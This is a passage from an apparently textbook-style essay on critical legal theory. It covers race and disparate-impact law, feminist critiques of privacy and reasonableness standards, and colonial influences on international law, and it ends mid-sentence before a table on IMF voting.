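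He admitted that his evidence might seem thin. The legal historian Mary Dudziak found much more in government archives and published it in "Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative" (1988). American diplomats repeatedly reported foreign newspaper coverage of lynchings and segregation. In 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused a room to Haiti's agriculture minister, who had come for a conference. In its *Brown* brief, the Justice Department told the Court that discrimination was damaging foreign relations, and quoted the Secretary of State as evidence. Within an hour of the decision, the Voice of America was broadcasting the news to eastern Europe.

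Dudziak's evidence shows that the government had a foreign-policy reason to oppose segregation and told the justices about it, but not that this reason persuaded them. Their opinion does not mention foreign affairs.

In 2011 the law professor Justin Driver criticised the thesis itself, arguing that neither race has a single set of interests. Black parents, for example, disagreed about whether they wanted integration or better black schools. The thesis is also hard to refute, since almost any decision that helps black people will also benefit some white people. Aziz Huq likewise asks what Bell counted as an "interest", and observes that he did not count everything. Driver also thought Bell gave too little credit to the black citizens who fought for change and the white judges who could have ruled against them.

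The point about credit is the weakest because, as Bell noted, the NAACP's own lawyers used the Cold War argument. It takes skill for a movement to find out what its opponents want and offer it to them. But Driver is right that "only" makes Bell's claim too strong. The claim is more useful as a hypothesis about timing, and testing it would require saying in advance which white interests count.

Michael Klarman gives a rival history in *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004). He agrees with Bell that courts rarely move far ahead of the country, but he gives more weight to broad social changes, such as black migration to northern cities, where black people could vote. In his account, some justices who detested segregation doubted that existing law forbade it but followed their values anyway, much as the realists would have expected.

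Klarman also thinks *Brown* achieved little directly. Ten years later, only about one in a hundred black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. He argues that the decision provoked a backlash which brought extreme segregationists to power, and that their televised violence against protesters then won northern support for civil rights laws. The historian David Garrow replied that *Brown* had also encouraged the protesters, including those who organised the Montgomery bus boycott.

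### The perpetrator's and the victim's perspective

In 1978 the law professor Alan Freeman described two ways of understanding discrimination. From the *perpetrator's perspective*, it consists of wrongful acts by particular people, and the law need only stop them. From the *victim's perspective*, it consists of conditions such as bad housing, poor schools and lack of work, and it continues until those conditions change. Freeman argued that American courts had mostly adopted the perpetrator's perspective. On that view, anyone who has not deliberately discriminated is innocent, and most of the conditions are nobody's fault.

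*Washington v. Davis* (1976) illustrates this. Applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had to pass a verbal ability test, which 57% of black applicants and 13% of white applicants failed. The test predicted success in training, but nobody had shown that it predicted good police work. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate the Constitution just because it affects one race more, and that challengers must prove a discriminatory purpose. That would have been hard to prove in this case, because the department had been recruiting black officers energetically.

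Justice Byron White worried that any other rule would cast doubt on a wide range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden the poor, and so the average black person, more than the rich. This is a serious practical problem, but his argument also partly concedes Freeman's point, since he was saying that such laws are common.

A statute can require more than the Constitution does. *Disparate impact* is the disproportionate effect of a neutral rule on a protected group. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces liability for it to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees without diplomas who had been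 promoted before the requirement was introduced did their jobs well. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids such requirements unless they are related to the job. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991.

### The Baldus study

Georgia sentenced Warren McCleskey, a black man, to death for killing a white policeman during a robbery in 1978. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus and two colleagues, who took a sample of 1,066 cases from 2,484 Georgia homicides of the 1970s. They collected data on more than 230 factors besides race, such as the defendant's record and the brutality of the crime. The raw death-sentence rates were:

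| Defendant | Victim | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 22% |
| White | White | 8% |
| White | Black | 3% |
| Black | Black | 1% |

The researchers used regression to compare similar cases, because killings of white people might have been worse crimes on average, for example because more of them happened during robberies. In a model with 39 non-racial factors, killing a white person multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3. If the killer of a white person had a 50% chance of a death sentence, the killer of a black person in a similar case would have had about a 19% chance. The defendant's own race made little difference overall. The effect of the victim's race was largest in cases of moderate severity, where prosecutors and juries had the most discretion.

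In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. The majority required him to prove that someone in his own case had acted with discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that McCleskey's argument, if accepted, would throw the whole criminal justice system into question. Justice William Brennan called this worry "a fear of too much justice". Powell later told his biographer that he would change his vote. Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991.

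Georgia's statute did not mention race, and perhaps nobody involved in McCleskey's case was aware of any bias. But together the state's prosecutors and juries punished the killing of white people more severely than the killing of black people. Randall Kennedy, a black law professor who became one of CRT's leading critics, pointed out in 1988 that the study could also support a different complaint, that the state was giving black communities less protection. The state could in principle have corrected this by executing more killers of black people, so statistics showing that a law works unequally may not be enough to decide how to make it equal.

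### A hundred to one

In 1986 Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack cocaine as for dealing 500 grams of powder cocaine. Crack is made from powder and has very similar effects, though crack, which people smoke, acts faster. In 2006 about 82% of people sentenced in federal court for crack offences were black, compared with 27% for powder offences.

Federal appeals courts upheld the law because Congress had not passed it to harm black people. Kennedy noted that about half the black members of the House had voted for it, when crack was devastating some black neighbourhoods. This is good evidence against a racist purpose, but it does not show that the ratio was sensible. From 1995 on, the federal commission that writes sentencing guidelines urged Congress to change it. In 2010 Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams, which cut the ratio to about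 18 to 1.

### Equal rules and unequal property

A neutral rule can preserve a racial gap even if everyone applies it fairly. Suppose one family has $100,000 and another has $10,000, because the government refused to insure mortgages in the black neighbourhood where the second family lived. The discrimination then ends. Both families save $2,000 a year, and the law lets both earn 3% on their savings, after tax:

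| | First family | Second family | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| After 30 years | $338,000 | $119,000 | $218,000 |

Because both families save the same amount, the gap after *t* years is the original gap multiplied by 1.03^*t*. After 30 years, the first family has 2.8 times as much as the second, down from ten times, but the difference in dollars has more than doubled. To catch up in that time, the second family would have to save about $6,600 a year.

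The rule would treat a poor white family the same way. It preserves a racial gap only because earlier discrimination created one, so a neutral policy, such as grants to anyone with little wealth, could also narrow that gap.

Cheryl Harris argued in "Whiteness as Property" (1993) that American law treated being white as a kind of property. In the slave states, being white protected a person from becoming someone else's property. Later, white people could sue for defamation if somebody called them black. Homer Plessy, whose challenge to segregated trains failed in 1896, argued that the railway deprived him of a valuable reputation for being white. The Supreme Court replied that if he was not white, he had no right to that reputation.

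Harris's more controversial claim is that the law continued to protect this property after segregation. When white applicants or workers challenge affirmative action, courts may treat the places they expected to get as rightfully theirs, even though earlier discrimination reduced the competition. This resembles the circular reasoning that Felix Cohen found in the law of brand names. A critic can answer that a person who expects an employer to ignore her race is not claiming a share of the gains from past discrimination. Harris's argument works better against seniority earned while black workers were excluded than against a young applicant's wish for equal treatment.

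In "Race, Reform, and Retrenchment" (1988), Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that civil rights law had ended most of the formal exclusion that marked black people as inferior, which she considered a real gain, but had done much less about their poverty. Once the "whites only" signs had gone, people could more easily blame that poverty on black people themselves, and conservatives could argue that no further legal reform was needed. Crenshaw still defended civil rights claims, because black people had few other ways to make other Americans listen. She also criticised critical legal studies for assuming that people obey mainly because legal ideas win their consent, when black Americans had often faced plain coercion.

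Charles Mills's *The Racial Contract* (1997) puts coercion at the centre of social contract theory. It describes an agreement among white people to count one another as full persons and to treat others as less than that. Mills finds the terms of this agreement in laws and treaties about slavery, conquest and citizenship, such as the 1790 US statute that let only a "free white person" become a naturalised citizen. He does not claim that all white people met and signed something. In his account, all white people benefit from the contract, though some reject it.

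If Mills is right, the same law can express consent among its makers and power over everybody else. His theory describes 1790 better than the present, since nonwhite citizens now vote and hold office. He thought philosophers should keep the contract and use it to work out what a society owes for having excluded people.

### Critics of CRT

Some CRT scholars argued that minority scholars have a distinctive voice because they have experienced racism, and that white academics had undervalued it. Kennedy, who is black, replied in "Racial Critiques of Legal Academia" (1989) that black scholars disagree with each other and that a writer's race is a poor guide to the quality of her work. He did not deny that law schools had excluded black people, but he wanted evidence that they were now ignoring good scholarship because of its authors' race.

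In *Beyond All Reason* (1997), Daniel Farber and Suzanna Sherry objected to critical race theory's use of stories. In one such story, Patricia Williams described how a shop assistant refused to let her in, apparently because she was black. Farber and Sherry argued that readers often can't check whether such stories are accurate or typical. They also attacked the idea that standards of merit merely reflect white people's power, arguing that it leaves only sinister explanations for the success of Jews and Asian Americans.

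Their demand for evidence is reasonable, and researchers can sometimes meet it. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 invented CVs. Those with typically white names received 50% more replies than similar ones with typically black names. The Baldus study also relies on statistics rather than personal stories.

Drawing partly on public choice, defenders of colour-blind law argue that if governments may distribute benefits by race, racial groups will compete for them, and the winners may not be the people with the best claim. In the 1980s Richmond, Virginia, where five of the nine council members were black, required its main contractors to subcontract 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. The eligible minorities included Eskimos and Aleuts, who were very unlikely to have suffered much discrimination in Richmond. The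 Supreme Court struck down the scheme in 1989.

A ban on racial classifications is simple and prevents this kind of abuse and much worse ones. But it does not stop officials from using a literacy test for the same purpose, as Louisiana did.

### Disparate impact since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order described a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes (quoted in Gaston 2025, *Trump Executive Order Takes Aim at Disparate-Impact Liability*). That overstates the law. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, challengers generally need strong statistical evidence that a particular policy caused significant harm, and if the policy has a legitimate goal, they must also show that a less discriminatory policy would achieve it.

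The order's supporters have a better argument, which is that an employer who fears a lawsuit over its statistics may quietly hire by race to improve them. The size of this effect is an empirical question, but a rule that actually required proof of a better alternative should keep it fairly small.

In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and other departments followed. According to the National Law Review, private individuals had been unable to enforce those rules since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the repeal ended the only remaining means of enforcement. Workers can still sue employers under Title VII (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026), because the statute itself contains the doctrine. In June 2026, however, the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines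 on hiring unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the department's opinion treats aptitude tests as presumptively related to the job. If courts agree, Duke Power's tests might be lawful today.

The largest change concerned voting. In 1980 the Supreme Court had held that the Voting Rights Act banned only intentional discrimination. Congress amended the Act in 1982 to cover any rule that "results in" unequal opportunity for minority voters. After the 2020 census, Louisiana, whose population is a third black, drew one majority-black district out of six. A federal judge found that the map was probably unlawful, so the state drew a second majority-black district. A group of "non-Black voters" then sued.

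In *Callais*, decided by six votes to three on 29 April 2026, the Court held the new map unconstitutional. It said that a state violates the relevant section of the Act only if the evidence strongly suggests that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. Challengers must now draw an alternative map that doesn't use race and serves the state's political aims equally well. They must also show that black and white voters differ in ways that party loyalty can't explain.

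Justice Samuel Alito argued for the majority that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination, and that Congress may enforce this right but not change it. He also feared that a party which lost seats would disguise a partisan complaint as a racial one. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a concurrence, thought the old approach had given racial groups nearly proportional representation, contrary to a colour-blind Constitution (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Redistricting*, 2026). Kagan replied that a state can now defend almost any map by saying it wanted to help a party. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* accuses the Court of undoing what Congress did in 1982.

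Both sides can appeal to consent, since large majorities in Congress passed the 1982 amendment to the Voting Rights Act, and two thirds of each house and three quarters of the states approved the Fifteenth Amendment. Kagan has the stronger argument about what Congress meant in 1982, because Congress rewrote the Act to remove the intent test. It is harder to say whether the Constitution allowed Congress to do that.

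Conservatives also sometimes look past a rule's neutral wording to its racial purpose or effect. In July 2025 the attorney general advised organisations with federal funding to examine the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria, advice that Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* finds hard to reconcile with the rule's repeal five months later. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Pupils from richer schools, where Asian Americans are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter the admissions lottery. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that a group of parents accuses the district of designing this neutral policy to admit more black and Latino children at Asian Americans' expense. Lower courts dismissed the case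 because Asian Americans were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. *Washington v. Davis* established that a racial effect violates the Constitution only if there is a racial purpose, and the justices must now decide whether such a purpose can violate it without a disproportionate effect.

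## Whose lives do legal standards describe, and what does law leave private?

A rule can favour men without mentioning sex, much as a literacy test could exclude black voters without mentioning race. Feminist legal scholars have argued that the absence of a rule can also favour men, because when courts and police stay out of the home, they leave the stronger person in charge.

### The family and the state

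Frances Olsen's *The Myth of State Intervention in the Family*, first published in 1985, applies to families what Robert Hale had argued about markets. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Law decides who counts as a family, including who is married to whom and whose child is whose.
2. It also gives family members power over one another. In the early nineteenth century a wife's wages belonged to her husband, and officials still return runaway children to their parents.
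3. These powers affect who gets their way in a quarrel, even if it never reaches a court.
4. A court that refuses to hear the weaker person's complaint leaves the stronger person's powers in place, so its refusal is not neutral.

People seldom notice this because they call only some of what the state does "intervention". Olsen describes a Massachusetts father who abandoned his family in extreme poverty. Neighbours took in his teenage daughter, and in 1806 a court ordered them to pay him for her work. Olsen found no evidence that anyone at the time regarded such policies as state intervention. In 1953, by contrast, a Nebraska court would not make a husband support his wife while they lived together, although it might well have done so if they had separated.

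Catharine MacKinnon (1989) argued in *The Liberal State* that a constitution which only restrains the government protects freedom for people who already have it, but cannot reach what men do to women without the government's help. In her words, "men's realm of private freedom is women's realm of collective subordination".

### Marital rape

The clearest example is the rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, reasoned that she had consented by marrying and could not withdraw that consent, although even Locke's traveller could end his tacit consent by leaving the country. When American states debated abolishing the rule in the 1980s, a Texas legislator told a newspaper that sex was "part of the [marriage] contract", and a South Dakota senator called the proposed law "an absolute intrusion into family life". But the exemption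 was itself a law, and it protected the husband rather than the wife.

In 1991 England's highest court abolished the rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and by 1993 every American state had made at least some marital rape a crime. According to the Human Dignity Trust, some Commonwealth countries still have a marital exemption, and the laws of many others do not mention marital rape. The United Nations reported in 2019 that only four in ten countries had criminalised it.

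India's criminal code still exempts a husband from the crime of rape if his wife is at least 18. Two Delhi judges disagreed in 2022 about whether this exemption was constitutional (The Pioneer, *SC to begin final hearing on pleas concerning marital rape*, 2026). The Supreme Court has set its final hearing for 9 and 10 December 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *SC To Hear Marital Rape Petitions For Final Hearing In December*, 2026). According to *Marital Rape Case* (Pandey, 2026), the government's position is that Parliament should decide.

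This is an appeal to electoral consent, and it has some force. Parliament kept the exemption when it replaced the colonial-era code in 2023, and Indian women vote at about the same rate as men. But few women can have chosen a candidate because of this issue, and fewer than one in six members of the lower house were women at the time.

### When officials do nothing

A Wisconsin father beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage. Social workers had received reports of abuse for two years and had recorded Joshua's injuries. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Constitution does not require a state to protect people from private violence. The majority said that officials had "stood by and did nothing" but had not made Joshua's position worse.

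Olsen's argument applies well here because a divorce court had given the father custody, and the county had returned Joshua to him after briefly keeping him in hospital. Justice Brennan added in dissent that the state had told anyone worried about a child to rely on its social workers, who then did not act. The majority, though, worried that officials who removed a child too soon would be sued for breaking up a family.

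*Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) is harder to defend, because the legislature had already acted. Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband, and a Colorado statute said that police "shall arrest" anyone who broke such an order. One evening in 1999 he took their three daughters. She repeatedly asked the police for help over about five hours, and they kept telling her to wait. He later drove to the police station and opened fire. Officers killed him and found the girls dead in his truck. Seven justices held that she was not constitutionally entitled to have the order enforced, because police traditionally have discretion even where a statute says "shall". The dissenting justices pointed out that states had passed such statutes because police were ignoring domestic violence.

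### Standards that describe men

Any rule about reasonable behaviour depends on some idea of how an ordinary person behaves. For centuries nearly all judges, jurors and legislators were men, and they naturally thought of the situations men got into. So a woman in a different situation could be judged unreasonable however sensibly she acted. MacKinnon writes that in discrimination law "male is the implicit reference for human".

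Provocation reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer lost control for a reason the law accepts. The traditional example was a husband who finds his wife with another man. Kiranjit Ahluwalia set fire to her husband's bed while he slept in 1989, after he had abused her for ten years. The English trial judge told the jury that provocation required a "sudden and temporary" loss of self-control, and the jury convicted her of murder. An appeal court later ordered a retrial, but only because of new psychiatric evidence. Since 2010 the loss of control has not had to be sudden, and a partner's infidelity alone no longer counts as a reason for it.

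Self-defence usually requires an imminent threat and a proportionate response, requirements that suit a fight between two men of similar strength. Yvonne Wanrow was five feet four and had a broken leg when she shot a large, drunk man who she believed was a danger to her and to children in the house. In 1977 Washington's supreme court reversed her conviction, partly because the jury instructions suggested that jurors should compare her with a man in a fight.

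The fault may lie in how judges apply a standard rather than in the standard itself. In 1991 Holly Maguigan examined 223 killings by battered women that had led to appeals, and found that at least three quarters happened during a confrontation. Ordinary self-defence law could have covered most of these women, so she blamed judges who applied it badly, for example by keeping evidence of past violence from the jury.

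The former law of rape is a stronger example. Many American courts required a woman to resist "to the utmost". In 1906 Wisconsin's supreme court overturned a conviction, ruling that a 16-year-old who had screamed and tried to get away had not resisted enough. The law professor Susan Estrich wrote of the woman such judges had in mind, "She is a real man." The courts also misjudged how people react to danger. In a 2017 study, 70% of 298 women who visited a Stockholm clinic after a rape reported significant involuntary paralysis during the attack. According to Panichas's *Rape, Autonomy, and Consent*, feminist critics argued from the early 1970s that such victims suffered first from the attacker and then from the law.

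Most American states have since dropped or weakened the resistance requirement. But UN Women's *No country in the world has reached full legal equality for women* (2026) reports that 54% of countries still do not define rape by lack of consent.

### Does a different standard change verdicts?

Kerry Ellison, who worked for the American tax authority, was frightened when a colleague she barely knew sent her notes and a long letter about his feelings for her. A trial judge thought his conduct trivial. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991) an appeals court disagreed and asked how the conduct would seem to a reasonable *woman*. The court reasoned that women are more often victims of sexual assault and so have more reason to worry about such behaviour, and that a "reasonable person" standard tends to reflect men's views. The Supreme Court nevertheless used the words "reasonable person" in a 1993 harassment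 case, and later added that courts should consider the plaintiff's position.

The *Ellison* court seems to have overestimated the difference between men and women. In 2001 Maria Rotundo and two colleagues combined 62 studies and found that women rated the same conduct as more harassing than men did, by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. A randomly chosen woman would therefore give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

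If the new "reasonable woman" standard works by making men judge as women do, it can't change much. On a jury of six men and six women, the average would move by at most 0.15 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of jurors who find harassment from 50% to about 56%. Studies have found small effects too. In 1997, Richard Wiener and colleagues found that the new standard helped complainants under some conditions, but in 1999 Barbara Gutek and colleagues reported that mock jurors decided much the same way under either standard. In 2004, Elissa Perry and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the standard and the results of real federal cases.

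Dan Kahan (2010) ran a similar experiment, giving 1,500 Americans the facts of an alleged rape in which the woman repeatedly said no but did not fight back. The legal definition of rape they were given had little or no effect on whether they wanted to convict. Their views about social hierarchy mattered much more, and women who favoured hierarchy were especially inclined to acquit.

Who judges a case may matter more than how the legal standard is worded. Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin (2010) compared male and female federal appeals judges in 13 areas of law. They found a clear difference only in sex discrimination cases, where men were about 10 percentage points less likely to side with the person alleging discrimination. Wording may still matter before trial, a stage that mock-jury studies can't test, because a prosecutor who must prove resistance may never bring the case.

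### Consent between unequals

MacKinnon doubts that consent shows much about freedom when the parties are unequal. Suppose an employee agrees to have dinner with her boss because he decides who gets promoted. If she would have agreed whether or not she wanted to, we can learn little from her "yes" about what she wanted. MacKinnon argues that rape law has the same problem, because women often respond to coercion by giving in and courts treat this as consent. She compares the assumption that women generally consent to sex with the assumption that they consent to their government.

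Critics reply that MacKinnon's view is itself demeaning, because it implies that women cannot agree to anything while inequality lasts. The objection is fair if she means that no woman's consent is ever real. But her argument supports the narrower claim that a court should consider what would have happened to the woman in the case if she had refused.

Carole Pateman found a similar problem in the social contract. Locke denied that kings ruled by nature as fathers do, but he thought that when husband and wife disagreed, the decision naturally fell to the man, as "the abler and the stronger". In *The Sexual Contract* (1988), Pateman argued that the story of free men agreeing to a government therefore relied on an earlier, unmentioned contract that gave men authority over women, including access to their bodies. The marriage contract gave this authority legal force. A woman could choose whether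 to marry but could not negotiate the terms, which included obedience. Pateman concluded that contracts can create subordination as well as freedom.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser replied in 1993 that Pateman's account describes modern marriage badly. A wife today may give way mainly because she earns less and would be poorer after a divorce, not because a contract makes her husband her master. Fraser seems right about countries with equal marriage laws, but Pateman's account still fits countries where a wife cannot legally refuse sex.

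Robin West gave a different explanation of why law suits men. In "Jurisprudence and Gender" (1988), she argued that most legal theory assumes people are physically separate individuals who mainly fear attack by others. She thought women are connected to others in ways that men are not, above all through pregnancy. They may value this connection, or experience it as an invasion when it is unwanted. In her view, law recognises neither experience well. It readily compensates a man for damage to his car, but does not easily treat an unwanted pregnancy as an injury. MacKinnon is more suspicious of supposedly female values such as care, because women may have learned them by having to please men.

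### Which women?

In 1990 Angela Harris accused both MacKinnon and West of *essentialism*, the assumption that all women share an experience that can be described apart from race and class. Her main example was rape. Under slavery, the law did not treat a white owner's rape of a black woman as a crime, and after emancipation white mobs used false accusations of rape as an excuse to lynch black men. A black woman may therefore fear both the rapist and the police. An account of rape that leaves out this history mainly describes white women, much as the "reasonable man" described men.

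Kimberlé Crenshaw had shown in 1989 how courts could make the same mistake. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no black women before 1964, so they were among the first to go. The court rejected their claim of sex discrimination because the company had hired white women, and told them to pursue race discrimination in a separate lawsuit. It would not let them combine the two. Figures for an invented firm show what this can miss:

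| Applicants | Number | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| White women | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Black men | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The firm hires 50% of women and 52% of men, and 50% of black applicants and 52% of white ones. Neither comparison looks suspicious, yet the firm rejects every black woman. Crenshaw called this kind of interaction between race and sex *intersectionality*.

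Another appeals court accepted a combined claim in 1980. But in 2011 Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues reported that plaintiffs who alleged more than one kind of discrimination were about half as likely to win as those who alleged one. This may be partly because people with weak cases allege everything they can.

### In defence of privacy

Liberals reply that privacy also protects women. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on a right to privacy to strike down a ban on contraceptives. MacKinnon objected, correctly, that this right did not help poor women pay for abortions. But even a right that only kept the government out mattered a good deal, because many states have banned most abortions since the Court withdrew constitutional protection in 2022.

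Police can also do harm by intervening. In a Milwaukee experiment in the late 1980s, researchers randomly decided whether police would arrest or only warn suspects in minor domestic assaults. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Harris found 23 years later that victims whose partners had been arrested were 64% more likely to have died, mostly from ordinary illnesses. Among black victims the figure was 98%. Nobody knows why. However, a pooled analysis of similar experiments found that arrest modestly reduced repeat violence.

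Olsen is right that no set of family laws is neutral. But some laws put more police in people's homes than others, and a woman can reasonably want fewer police there, especially if she has Harris's reasons for fearing them.

### Laws that women won

Women have changed much of the law, which would be hard to explain if law simply served men. MacKinnon herself helped persuade American courts that sexual harassment is sex discrimination. Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon (2012) studied policies on violence against women in 70 countries from 1975 to 2005 and found that strong, independent feminist movements explained them better than national wealth or the number of women in government. Campaigners have also won repeal of laws that let a rapist escape punishment by marrying his victim. Kuwait became the eighth country since 2014 to repeal one, according to Equality Now's *Our impact over time* (2026).

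The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law* project compares women's legal position in 190 economies. Its latest results, from the World Bank's *Women's economic opportunity laws only half enforced globally* (2026), give these average scores out of 100:

| What the score covers | Average |
|---|---|
| Laws on paper | 67 |
| Enforcement | 53 |
| Policies and services needed to apply the laws | 47 |

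Over two years, 68 economies passed 113 reforms that helped women. Madagascar and Somalia, for example, lifted bans on women working in industries such as construction. Yet only 4% of women live in economies with nearly full legal equality. Safety from violence is one of the weakest areas. A World Bank director said countries have only a third of the safety laws they need, and that enforcement fails 80% of the time.

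The enforcement score records the opinions of people who know each country's law, not a count of arrests or judgments. Kitco's *World Bank report highlights 'shockingly large' gap between gender equality laws* (2026) reports that more than 2,600 lawyers, academics, officials and others contributed to the data. Their opinions may be too gloomy or too generous, but they help separate enforcement from the law as written, which a list of statutes could not do. Colorado's arrest law belongs under the score for written law, and what the police did when Jessica Gonzales called belongs under the enforcement score.

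## Does international law carry colonial and great-power interests?

A woman who dislikes her country's marriage law can campaign for a different legislature, but the world has no legislature. States make international law mainly by signing treaties, and a treaty is usually said to bind a state because the state agreed to it. A farmer in Kenya has therefore consented to a treaty only if her government had a real choice about signing it and represented her when it signed.

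Customary international law can bind states without their signing a treaty. It consists of practices that states follow because they think the law requires them to. A state that keeps objecting while a custom is forming may escape it, but a new state inherits every custom already in force. The American international lawyer José Alvarez (2010), in *What is to be done?*, describes custom as "imposed on decolonized nations without their real consent". A country that became independent in 1960 was in much the same position as Hume's peasant, who was born under a government that others had set up.

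### Who counted as a state

Antony Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that sovereignty, the central idea of international law, took shape in the colonies. In the usual history, European states worked out rules for dealing with each other as equals and later extended them to everybody else. In Anghie's account, European lawyers had to explain why their governments could seize land in Africa and Asia but not from each other. They answered that societies outside Europe were uncivilised and so not fully sovereign. Such a society had no legal standing to object to conquest, and Europeans could claim a duty to civilise it.

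Anghie finds this reasoning in the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who wrote about the conquest of the Americas in the sixteenth century, and in British lawyers of the 1890s. One of them, John Westlake, thought a civilised country needed a government under which Europeans could live as they did at home. China was at best a doubtful case under this *standard of civilisation*. After losing a war over the opium trade, it signed a treaty aboard a British warship in 1842 that gave Britain Hong Kong, 21 million silver dollars and access to five ports. Later treaties exempted Britons in China from Chinese courts and kept Chinese tariffs at around 5%. Chinese lawyers came to call these *unequal treaties*, but a threat of force did not invalidate a treaty under the law of the time.

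Fourteen governments, none of them African, met at the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885 and agreed that a state claiming new territory on the African coast must notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect trade. Contrary to a common belief, they did not draw most of Africa's borders.

Europeans also claimed African land through treaties with local rulers. Their lawyers had to treat a ruler as sovereign enough to sign away his land but not sovereign enough to keep it. The legal status of these treaties still mattered in 2002, when the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, decided Cameroon's case against Nigeria over the Bakassi peninsula. Britain had promised in 1884 to protect the local chiefs, but in 1913 it agreed to a border that gave Bakassi to Germany. Nigeria argued that Britain could not give away what belonged to the chiefs. The Court ruled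 for Cameroon by 13 votes to 3, treating such agreements with local rulers as a way of running a colony and not as treaties between states. It also relied on Nigeria's acceptance of the border for years after independence.

Anghie is convincing about how lawyers justified empire. His larger claim about sovereignty is less convincing, because European rulers also developed the idea in disputes with popes, emperors and one another. His argument that the civilising mission keeps returning in new forms, such as lenders' demands for "good governance", is harder to test. When creditors want an African government to reform its courts, the demand may well resemble Westlake's thinking, but creditors made similar demands of Greece after 2010.

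### What new states inherited

New states kept their colonial borders under a principle called *uti possidetis*, which Spain's former colonies in America had used. African governments adopted it in 1964 because they feared endless wars over territory. Only Morocco and Somalia, which both had claims on their neighbours, objected. This is better evidence of consent than most governments have for their borders, but it shows only that governments consented, not the people they governed. In 1962 a British commission found that the Somalis of northern Kenya overwhelmingly wanted to join Somalia, but Britain left the region in Kenya.

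Foreign companies also held long concessions to extract oil and minerals, and Western lawyers argued that a new government had to honour them or pay full compensation. In 1951 a British judge, Lord Asquith, arbitrated a dispute over a 75-year oil concession that the ruler of Abu Dhabi had granted in 1939. Abu Dhabi's own law would normally have governed the contract, but Asquith thought it fanciful to look for modern commercial law in what he called a "very primitive region". He applied what he called the principles of civilised nations, which closely resembled English law. The ruler still won most of the disputed seabed.

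Former colonies soon had a majority in the UN General Assembly, and they used it to assert *permanent sovereignty over natural resources*. A 1962 resolution, passed by 87 votes to 2, let governments nationalise foreign property if they paid "appropriate" compensation in accordance with international law. In 1974 the former colonies called for a *New International Economic Order*, with better prices for raw materials, more aid and control over foreign companies. Their Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States left compensation to the law of the nationalising state. It passed by 120 votes to 6, but Britain, the United States and West Germany voted against it.

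Libya relied on these resolutions after it nationalised two American oil companies' concessions. In 1977 the arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, ruled that the 1962 resolution stated customary law because countries of every kind had supported it, but that the Charter did not because the main investing countries had voted against it. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rule that new states were bound by old customary rules on property they had never agreed to, since it let six rich countries stop 120 others from changing those rules.

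Dupuy had a reasonable argument, since the General Assembly has no general power to legislate and a rule that the main investing countries reject can hardly count as custom. The poorer countries still made some gains. In 1982 another tribunal held that Kuwait could lawfully end an American company's concession early if it paid compensation, and by then most big oil exporters owned their oil industries. But the New International Economic Order never came into being. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, many of the governments that had demanded it needed new loans and lost most of their bargaining power.

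### Votes and vetoes

The UN Charter gives five countries a permanent seat on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. These countries can also veto any amendment that would take the veto away. Only four of the 51 founding members were African, and later members had to accept the Charter as it stood. Benvenisti and Downs (2014), in *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent*, report that the legal scholar Joseph Weiler compares most states' consent to such arrangements with the consent we give when we upgrade a computer's operating system.

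The Security Council veto has served Russia as well as the West. Russia, counting the Soviet Union, has used it more than 120 times and the United States more than 80, while Britain and France have not used it since 1989. It lets one government overrule all the others, as the United States did in June and September 2025 when it vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that the Council's other 14 members supported. The best defence of the veto is that the great powers would not have joined the UN without it. That is probably true and is a reason to tolerate the veto, but it also implies that the great powers got these terms because of their power.

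At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, votes depend mainly on the size and openness of a country's economy:

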